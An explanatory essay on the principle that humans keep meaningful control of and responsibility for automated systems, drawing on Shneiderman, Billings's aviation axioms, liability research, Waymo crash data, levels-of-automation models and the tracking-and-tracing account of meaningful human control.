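# Human Control of and Responsibility for Automated Systems: A Principle of Human-Centered AI

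## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

Human-centered AI is an approach to design in which AI extends what people can do while they stay in control and answer for the results. One of its principles is that people must have meaningful control of technology and that they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcomes. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of research on how people use computers, stated this principle in 2021. It applies to anything that acts partly by itself, such as an autopilot, a thermostat, a car that parks itself or a missile battery. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from aviation. Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon who became a NASA researcher, wrote that reasoning down in 1991 for airliner cockpits.

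### Shneiderman's three claims

The statement appears in *Human-Centered AI* (2021), published in Issues in Science and Technology. Shneiderman predicts that technology design will progress faster as more people recognise that humans must have "meaningful control of technology" and are "responsible for the outcomes ...". He adds that people who depend on automation for their work must be able to anticipate what happens, "because they, not the machines, are responsible".

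The principle makes three different kinds of claim. The first is a demand that people have meaningful control, which implies that some currently lack it. Shneiderman does not define "meaningful", but roughly it means enough control for a system to follow human reasons and for its outcomes to be traceable to people who can answer for them. The second claim states as fact that people are responsible, whatever the designers have done. The scope of that responsibility widens considerably between the two sentences, from the outcomes of people's own actions to whatever happens when they rely on a machine. The third claim, about anticipation, is a conclusion based on the reason introduced by "because".

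Shneiderman's model for a system that people can anticipate is the computer desktop, where the user sees a file and the trash can, drags the file to the trash and hears it land. He calls this direct manipulation, and he was defending it long before the essay. In a public debate, he argued that users should keep such control, while Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab preferred delegating to software agents (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

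Shneiderman writes that the principle should apply "strongly" to the military, because responsibility within a chain of command is a core value there. A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass down and reports pass up. Command responsibility is narrower: it is the legal rule that makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Shneiderman grants that the case for autonomy in defensive systems can be strong, but concludes that "no weapons systems should be fully autonomous".

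The principle does not call for as much human control as possible. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, warns of both excessive automation, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and excessive human control. A car might reasonably stop its driver from tailgating, but he finds it harder to say whether it should also prevent the driver from going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, since the driver may be a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

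### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. The term is broad enough to include a dishwasher, since Sheridan, in *Automation*, applies it to any work that a machine or computer does for people faster, more accurately or more economically than they could by hand.

Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose among courses of action without a person directing each choice. A conveyor belt is automated but not autonomous. NASA's Mars rovers have some autonomy, because a rover picks its own way around a rock while controllers on Earth choose its destination and deal with equipment failures. So autonomy comes in degrees, and a machine can have it for one task but not another.

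The rover's controllers exercise supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine carries out the steps. Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. An airline pilot does all six on an ordinary flight and may spend only minutes flying by hand.

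More automation therefore need not mean less human control. Shneiderman's example is the programmable thermostat, whose owner controls the temperature of the house better than someone who has to light a stove. He also points out that people and machines can control the same thing on different time scales. In an aircraft, computers adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots control the flight minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers make decisions about it hour by hour, and managers decide on maintenance week by week, so who controlled the aircraft depends on the period in question.

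Advocates of human-centered design reject full autonomy, and some exclude it by definition. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, complain that the field's name has no clear definition and propose one that requires "No full autonomy", meaning that people must always be able to intervene. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, accepts that AI systems may now be collaborators as well as tools, but only if people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Shneiderman resists the idea of AI as a collaborator. Excluding full autonomy by definition does not show that a fully autonomous system would be worse, only that it would not count as human-centered.

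### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsibility" has several senses, and arguments about machines go wrong when people switch between them without saying so. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A single imaginary case can show how they differ. A pilot engages the autopilot for a descent and sets it to level off at 5,000 feet. Because of a software fault, the aircraft keeps descending and clips some trees, and several passengers are hurt.

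*Causal* responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The fault, the pilot's decision to engage the autopilot, and the programmer's mistake all pass this test. Machines can be responsible in this sense, and so can events that involve no actor.

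*Assigned* responsibility, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. US rules define the pilot in command partly as someone designated to that role before or during the flight, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The role includes watching the autopilot. The autopilot has the task of holding altitude, but on this account a machine can have tasks but not duties.

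*Legal* responsibility covers what the law requires and what a court can enforce. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it, and lets the pilot break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A court decides separately whether the pilot in the example must pay damages or face punishment (liability, in the strict sense). Porter and colleagues hold that a party is liable only if it was a cause of what happened. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, notes an exception in which the law holds one party vicariously responsible for what another did. For example, an airline may have to pay for its pilot's error without having contributed to it.

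*Moral* responsibility is about whether the pilot deserves blame, which depends on the details. If the altimeter showed the descent and the pilot was reading a newspaper, the pilot is surely to blame. If the same fault had frozen the altimeter at 5,000 feet, at night and in cloud, it is hard to see what the pilot did wrong. But the pilot's assigned responsibility and duty under the regulation are the same in both cases.

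### Billings's premise, axiom and corollaries

When *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) was published, airlines had flown highly automated two-pilot aircraft for about ten years, and accident rates had stayed level or fallen over that time. Billings was worried about a small new class of accident, in which the crew and the automation each behaved more or less as usual but the combination failed. The airlines' trade association had complained in 1989 that the industry lacked a scientifically based philosophy of automation, and he set out to supply one.

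He begins with a premise, and labels it an assumption: the human operator will continue "to bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of flight operations". From this comes the axiom that the human operator must be in command. Six corollaries follow, here in his wording:

- "To command effectively, the human operator must be involved." The pilot needs an active role, whether flying the aircraft or managing whatever is flying it. Billings's warning example is a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco, whose crew missed several visible signs that the autopilot was working at its limits after an engine failure.
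- "To be involved, the human operator must be informed." Without information, decisions approach randomness. Billings thinks too much of it can be at least as dangerous as too little.
- "The human operator must be able to monitor the automated systems." Digital equipment fails in unpredicted ways. Most aircraft of the time alerted the pilot only once something had failed, and then expected an immediate takeover from someone who had not been following the machine's work.
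- "Automated systems must be predictable." A pilot spots a fault by comparing what the system does with a mental picture of what it normally does, so a system with no settled normal behaviour hides its own faults.
- "The automated systems must also be able to monitor the human operator." People fail as well. Crews had at least twice closed the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engined airliner in flight, an action that a computer could query before carrying it out.
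- "Each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent." Neither a controller nor a computer can tell that a pilot has strayed from the plan without having the plan. Pilots supply it by filing a flight plan and entering it in the flight computer, and Billings wanted information to flow the other way too.

Shneiderman's demand that people be able to anticipate what the machine will do repeats the corollary about predictability from thirty years earlier. In the meantime, the principle's scope had widened beyond aircraft. Billings himself later restated the premise without mentioning aircraft, and *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) quotes his version: "Humans are responsible for outcomes in human-machine systems."

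### From responsibility to control

Billings starts from responsibility and argues that because pilots are responsible for their aircraft, they are owed control of them. Sidney Dekker, who worked for Billings as a research assistant and later wrote widely on safety, recalls him making the same argument about air traffic controllers. In Dekker's account in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Billings argued that we will in the end hold the controller responsible, and that nobody can be responsible for something "over which they don't have full authority". Dekker considers it an ethical dilemma as well as a technical one when a system takes decisions away from people who remain answerable for them.

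Billings's step from responsibility to authority is persuasive, but it does not fully establish the axiom. If it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they have no authority over, designers can give the pilot authority, or the rest of us can hold the manufacturer or the airline responsible instead. Billings's conclusion follows only if the second option is ruled out. American aviation law more or less rules it out, since the regulation gives the pilot responsibility and final authority in the same sentence. In a field without such a rule, someone has to argue for keeping the operator responsible.

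Billings has another argument that does not need the premise. Automation is fallible, so somebody must be there to notice a failure, correct it and carry on until the machine recovers. Automation must therefore never put an aircraft into a state that the crew could not manage if the automation failed. Until designers prove conclusively that their systems will not fail or fall short, Billings argues, the pilot stays in command. This argument depends on how good the machines are and how good people are at catching their mistakes. In 1991 Billings could write that people bring a flexibility which computers cannot match and perhaps never will. Better computers do not weaken the argument from responsibility, which is probably why it has been so widely adopted outside aviation.

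### Law, morality or a rule for designers

"Humans are responsible" can still mean three different things, and what would support one of them may be no help to the others.

If the principle is a claim about present law, it needs only a citation, and for aircraft there is one. Even for aircraft, Speciale and Venhuizen observe in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often do not settle who is in command when more than one pilot is in the cockpit. For AI in general, Porter and colleagues report that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so a court cannot hold an AI system liable. This supports the words "not the machines", but it does not establish which person is liable, or whether anyone is. Legislatures can also change the law, and showing that a rule exists does not justify it.

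As a moral claim, the sentence needs an account of when blame is fair. The part about machines is again the easier one. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. But people must also meet conditions to be morally responsible, normally including knowledge and control. Billings argues that pilots need control because they are responsible. This does not work for moral responsibility, because a pilot's lack of control over the outcome is a reason to doubt that the pilot is responsible. His argument works when "responsible" has its legal or assigned sense, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for something without giving them authority over it.

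The remaining possibility is to read the sentence as an instruction to designers to build systems that people can be responsible for. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* explicitly defends this reading, arguing that developers should divide tasks between people and machines, and assign responsibilities, so that somebody can answer for the machines. It is also the reading that fits most of Shneiderman's essay, which goes on to recommend activity logs, safety management and independent oversight. Governments have supported the general idea too. According to one of the replies collected in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, more than 50 countries had endorsed international guidelines with "human-centric" AI as a core goal.

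Endorsements show that the principle is popular. It also needs evidence that systems built this way are safer or more useful than the alternatives, and that the people in charge can do what the design requires of them. Porter and colleagues test any assigned role by whether the person can do the task with the abilities and support they actually have. They give the example of expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, which fails this test.

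## Does progress in technology depend on human control and responsibility?

Shneiderman's forecast that technology design will progress faster as people accept the principle is, as he puts it, something he believes. His essay for Issues in Science and Technology contains no separate argument for it, but his other writings supply most of one:

1. People who must answer for an outcome want tools whose behaviour they can predict.
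2. People adopt predictable tools and avoid unpredictable ones.
3. When somebody must answer for a failure, somebody investigates it and fixes the cause.
4. So designs improve faster when people have control and responsibility than when they do not.

In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), Shneiderman argues that responsibility and predictability are linked. He observes that most operators accept responsibility for what their computers do, and that designers of financial, medical and military systems therefore give them detailed feedback. His evidence on adoption is thinner. He mentions pilots who disengage their autopilots, and owners of video recorders who doubt that they can program one to record a future show. The pilots are a fair example, but the video recorders followed their settings exactly, and their owners had trouble because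 the settings were hard to use.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls responsibility for mistakes a "powerful driver of design advancements", such as activity logs and clearer feedback, after which retraining and redesign happen "rapidly". He gives no figures and mostly assumes that failures get fixed when somebody has to answer for them. That is a reasonable guess, but people who expect blame for a failure also have a reason to hide it.

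Shneiderman's conclusion goes further than any of this, because "accelerate" implies a comparison with how fast designs would have improved otherwise, and he never makes that comparison. His argument also works best if the person who controls the machine is also responsible for it. A manufacturer that has to pay for failures has a reason to fix them whether or not the user controls anything.

### Lifts, cameras and gearboxes

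Shneiderman gives the lift as an example of a machine that combines extensive automation with suitable human control. The passenger presses a button, which lights up. A display shows where the car is, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Software coordinates several lifts and positions them according to the time of day. Triply redundant safety systems stop the car from falling even if a cable breaks, and firefighters and moving crews can override the normal controls.

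The lift is a predictable machine that people adopted, but it is a poor example of responsibility in practice. As Shneiderman notes, the automated design replaced a human operator. Passengers now press the buttons themselves, but they only choose a floor, and nobody blames them if the lift falls. The owner or the manufacturer may have to answer for it, and neither of them is in the lift. Shneiderman partly concedes the point about control, since he accepts that computers can take over more of a task once its setting is standard, and he gives a lift shaft as an example of such a setting.

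The phone camera fits Shneiderman's argument better. The user frames the picture, zooms and picks the moment, while software sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), the published text of his debates with Pattie Maes, includes his story about an earlier camera. Alan Wexelblat used Shneiderman's autofocus camera to photograph one debate, and nearly all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took some of the responsibility because he hadn't explained the camera. He thought Wexelblat might also be responsible as its user, and that the manufacturer might be too, because the design gave no warning. In 2020 he wrote that knowledgeable phone users avoid this mistake by touching the screen where they want the focus.

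So users gained control and the camera got better, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to responsibility. People don't sue phone companies over blurred photographs, and the companies already have a reason to fix the focus because they want to sell phones.

Automatic transmissions fit Shneiderman's argument less well. He describes the early ones as poor and says that engineers refined them until they generally outperformed drivers in smoothness and energy use, which took several decades. Drivers could still take control on steep hills and icy roads, but most of the time they gave up choosing the gear, and they accepted this once the transmission did it better than they could.

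Shneiderman's other examples come from regulation. To people who fear that rules on AI will slow innovation, he replies that safety and efficiency requirements for cars led to "massive innovation", and that drug safety rules were essential to the pharmaceutical industry's commercial success. He spends one sentence on each example and gives no data. Even if he is right about both, the rules make manufacturers answer to a regulator. They do little to give users control, and a patient who takes a pill, for example, has no control over how it works.

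### Does liability speed up innovation?

Economists have studied a question close to Shneiderman's, whether legal liability encourages or discourages innovation, because liability varies between places and over time. In theory it could do either. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, presents the reasoning in favour of liability, which is that making firms pay for the harm their products do gives them an incentive to make safer ones. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, quote the business scholar Michael Porter, who wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, judged the evidence inconclusive and warned against basing policy on anecdotes.

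In a pioneering study published the year before, Viscusi and Moore compared large US firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs also did more research for their size. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent, but at very high levels the effect turned negative. Such a comparison cannot easily rule out that firms in risky, fast-moving industries simply buy more insurance and do more research.

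Galasso and Luo, economists at Toronto and Harvard, looked instead at changes in the law. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what doctors stood to lose from a malpractice suit. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, they report that the caps reduced patenting in medical instruments by roughly 14 percent. In their explanation, doctors who can be sued buy equipment that makes injuries less likely, and inventors respond to the demand. This is the result closest to Shneiderman's argument, because the doctors who use the tools want better ones when they are responsible for the outcome.

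Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect for implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with such implants, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued the silicone suppliers. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' business, and more and more of them withdrew from the market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymer, so a general loss of demand for implants is unlikely to explain the result. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress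 exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

Many suppliers left when the lawsuits threatened them with responsibility for something they did not control. DuPont did not design Vitek's implants, and large suppliers had routinely warned device makers that they were not responsible for testing them. So although the case looks bad for the idea that responsibility drives progress, it involved responsibility without authority. Billings and Dekker objected to this because it is unfair, and the implant case suggests that it can also be bad for innovation.

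Manufacturers do control their designs, and for them the effect was milder. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, defendants introduced new products in the affected category at a rate about 40 percent lower. The rate recovered soon afterwards. Neither patenting nor the introduction of new products in other categories slowed. Products introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe adverse events than those introduced before it.

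Legal responsibility therefore slowed these firms for a while and made their devices safer. That counts as faster progress only if progress means better products rather than more of them, and Shneiderman does not say which he means. Galasso and Luo also found that the likelihood of litigation depended significantly on whether the public could see reports of adverse events. A firm that knows this has a reason to hide its failures, which weakens the idea that responsibility leads to failures being investigated.

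Most of this evidence is about American medical devices, and patents are a rough measure of progress. The studies also compare only differences in who is liable and for how much, so they cannot show whether giving users more control over a machine makes it improve faster.

### Maes's case for delegation

Maes argued in 1997 that people would have to give up some control because they had too much to do. Twenty years earlier, a typical computer had one user, who had organized every file on it. By then the web was vast, unstructured and always changing, and its new users had little training and were using computers for more and more tasks. Adding sliders and buttons could not solve this. People delegate when they are overloaded, and Maes expected them to delegate to software. Her group had built a system called Kasbah for buying and selling second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could ask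 $12 for it, set a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and leave a software agent to negotiate the sale.

Maes answered the complaint that delegation means losing control by comparing it with taking a car to a mechanic. She does not know exactly how the mechanic will fix the car, and she does not mind as long as the result is satisfactory and saves her time. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would not want to do it herself. But Maes kept much of what Shneiderman wanted. She held that users must understand their agents, be able to bypass them and take responsibility for them, and she worked on tasks where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could be useful beneath the surface as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

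Later events have supported Maes's view of what people will adopt. Shneiderman told the same audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success, which was fair at the time, and that human-like interfaces would not be the future of computing. Chatbots are now among the most widely used software in the world, even though they can give different answers to the same question. People will evidently adopt a tool they cannot predict if it is useful enough.

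### Cars without drivers

Driverless cars are a harder test than web suggestions, because a poor suggestion does little harm. In 2020, Shneiderman doubted that cars in which passengers could read or sleep would be possible within a decade, and he judged that the self-driving cars of the time had "inadequate human control". Two years later, he wrote that letting people decide how much control to keep is "far safer" than aiming for full automation.

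Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
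| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The figure for serious injuries reflects about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58.

Waymo chose the method, but its crash counts come from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, and anyone can download the data. The human benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than the record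 of a sober driver in a new car.

Waymo's researchers have also published a peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a difference of 68 percent (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The difference varied widely between cities. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026)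 presents Austin as an exception. In Waymo's own comparison, however, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90 percent. The result depends on which crashes a study counts and which drivers it compares Waymo with.

Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that none of the cities gets much snow. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that, according to the trade association NAMIC, insurers need data on the cause, severity and cost of crashes before they can rate automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Still, where Waymo operates, its cars crash less overall than human drivers do, and the people inside have no part in the driving.

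### Does the company's supervision save the claim?

A defender of Shneiderman can reply that people still control the robotaxis and answer for them, but from outside the car. Waymo decides when a version of its software is safe enough to release. It must report crashes to the federal regulator, which can investigate and take corrective action. Shneiderman allowed for this arrangement in 2020, when he expected that cars might eventually need less control from drivers and more supervision from regional centres, which would oversee thousands of cars much as air traffic controllers oversee aircraft.

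The reply is right about responsibility. A company that must report every crash involving an injury, and may have to pay for the harm, has strong reasons to find out what went wrong. The robotaxi record fits the view that responsibility helps designs improve, although it does not prove that responsibility was the cause.

Robotaxis give much less support to the claim that progress depends on human control than to the claim that it depends on responsibility. If deciding when to release software counts as controlling the car, then every product with a manufacturer is under human control, including the fully autonomous systems that Shneiderman opposes, and the claim about control could never be false. Shneiderman's demand that users be able to anticipate what automation will do hardly applies either. Like passengers in a lift, robotaxi passengers depend on automation completely, yet they need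 to anticipate little more than the destination, and nobody holds them responsible for the driving.

The claim can be tested again if it specifies what the company must be able to do, such as stopping the whole fleet at once or predicting how new software will behave at a difficult junction. If fleets whose operators lacked these abilities became safer just as quickly, that would be evidence against the claim. To test control inside the car, researchers could run the same software with and without a driver who can take over at any moment. If the cars without a driver crashed less, the override would be making the cars with a driver more dangerous.

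The claim about responsibility would be in doubt if some states freed robotaxi companies from both liability and crash reporting, and crash rates there kept falling as fast as elsewhere. Something partly similar has happened with medical devices. In 2008 the US Supreme Court shielded devices that had passed the strictest federal safety review from product liability suits under state law. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices declined, and that this prevented the fall in new products that usually accompanies litigation. But the manufacturers still had to satisfy the federal regulator, so the ruling doesn't show what happens when nobody has to answer for a product.

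## What counts as meaningful control of an automated system?

A company decides when to release a robotaxi's software. Whether that gives it control of the robotaxi depends on what "control" means, and researchers have given three main answers. Engineers in the 1970s used a single scale, on which people lose control as machines do more of the work. Shneiderman measures human control on a separate scale from automation. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology instead ask whether a system responds to human reasons, and whether somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it does.

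### Ten levels on one scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, along with the vehicles' arms and sensors. Their 188-page report became famous for a list of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the form that later researchers mostly use, the list runs roughly as follows:

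1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
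8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A satnav that offers three routes is at level 3, and a phone that installs an update overnight unless its owner postpones it is at level 6. Each step up the list shifts some power from the person to the computer, so on this scale more automation always means less human control.

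A single number is too crude to describe how automated a machine is when it does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a hospital scanner might take images and mark suspicious spots automatically but leave the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effect on people, including their workload, their awareness of the situation, and whether they become complacent or lose their skills.

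Shneiderman objects that even with the four stages, the model still implies that full automation is the goal. This seems a little unfair, since the model treats lost skills as a drawback, which can easily be a reason to stop short of full automation. But he is right that within each stage, more automation still means less human control.

The scale leaves out some of what gives a person control. In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a remote manipulator called SUPERMAN in the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at MIT, Sheridan's university. To make it unscrew a nut, the operator guided the arm through the necessary positions, entered commands for gripping, turning and testing whether the nut had come free, and saved the sequence. Pressing one button then ran the whole sequence. The arm needed no approval along the way, which puts it at level 7 or above. Yet the operator had specified every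 step and could take over immediately by pulling on the control stick. That is arguably more control than a person has at level 3, where they choose from a short list that a computer drew up.

Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that the level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected". The US Society of Automotive Engineers uses a similar scale for cars, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions fail to match real-life observations.

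### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" and admits that he had repeated the idea in his own textbook. In 2020 he replaced the single scale with a square with two axes, divided into four quadrants. Automation increases from left to right, and human control increases from bottom to top.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera |
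| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for both high human control and high automation, particularly when a task is complex, poorly understood and different each time. But he also identifies some situations where the human should have nearly all the control and others where the computer should.

Full machine control is right when the machine has to act fast. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons operate when there is "no time for human intervention or control", so Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once many of the devices are in use. People should have full control when they want to master something themselves. A machine that played the piano for someone learning it would defeat the purpose, even if it played better. Shneiderman's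 other examples are baking and playing with children.

Shneiderman marks the two excesses he warns against as danger zones at the edges of the square. Excessive automation is on the far right, and his main example is MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Its designers believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Shneiderman also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which warned against introducing automation "because we can".

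Human control is excessive when a design lets people make deadly mistakes. The remedy is usually an interlock, a device that blocks an action under dangerous conditions. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door shut above 600°F, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Shneiderman approves of all these interlocks, though each takes some control away from a person.

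Xu's version of the framework treats the whole quadrant with high automation and low human control as over-automation, which would make an airbag a design failure. Shneiderman's version avoids this by confining the danger to the edge of the diagram, but it doesn't clearly distinguish an airbag from MCAS, because both are highly automated and give people very little control. MCAS was dangerous because the pilots needed to act and had time to, but nobody had told them how. A driver has no time to do anything about an airbag. To distinguish the two cases, a designer has to know how much time people have and what they understand, which the diagram doesn't show.

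### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Under Shneiderman's principle, human control should be "meaningful", a word that campaigners against autonomous weapons had already made popular. *Killer Robots* (2013) is a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and considered it legal if the system applied the laws of war properly.

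Article 36 pointed out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have somebody who set some of the limits of its mission. If that is enough for human control, the government's promise excludes nothing. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
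- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

An "individual attack" may include several targets, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and context.

The phrase soon caught on, including in treaty talks, but people often left out what was to be controlled. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that it could then mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack, and urged people to specify which. Shneiderman's "meaningful control of technology" is unspecific in the same way. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and that people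 who agree on it as an ideal disagree about how to apply it.

### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most detailed definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may just press a button whenever a light comes on. Even a person whose deliberate actions significantly affect the outcome may lack meaningful control if they misjudge what the system can do or cannot respond in time.

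Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who knows he should help someone in trouble outside but cannot make himself leave the house fails the first test. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but she fails the second test because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turn the two tests into conditions on the system and the people around it.

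*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer relies on a system to detect whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact if two conditionals hold:

- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
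- If children were not present, the system would not indicate that they were.

Both are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a record of correct answers does not prove them. In a well-known experiment, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and labeled new photographs correctly. But it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its good results on ordinary photographs had hidden this.

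The same test applies to reasons. If the officer's moral reasons for attacking changed, the system's behaviour would have to change too. No real system manages this in every possible situation, so someone has to decide how reliably it must do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that threshold open, and also whose reasons count, provided they are human. For instance, a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even when its owner interprets them eccentrically. Designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

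*Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who designed or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The model is the drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Tracing can also lead to someone other than the person at the controls. If a pilot did every check they reasonably could, responsibility for a failure may lie with the engineers or the inspectors.

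Meaningful control requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Together the two groups know everything they need to, and nobody intends any misuse, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

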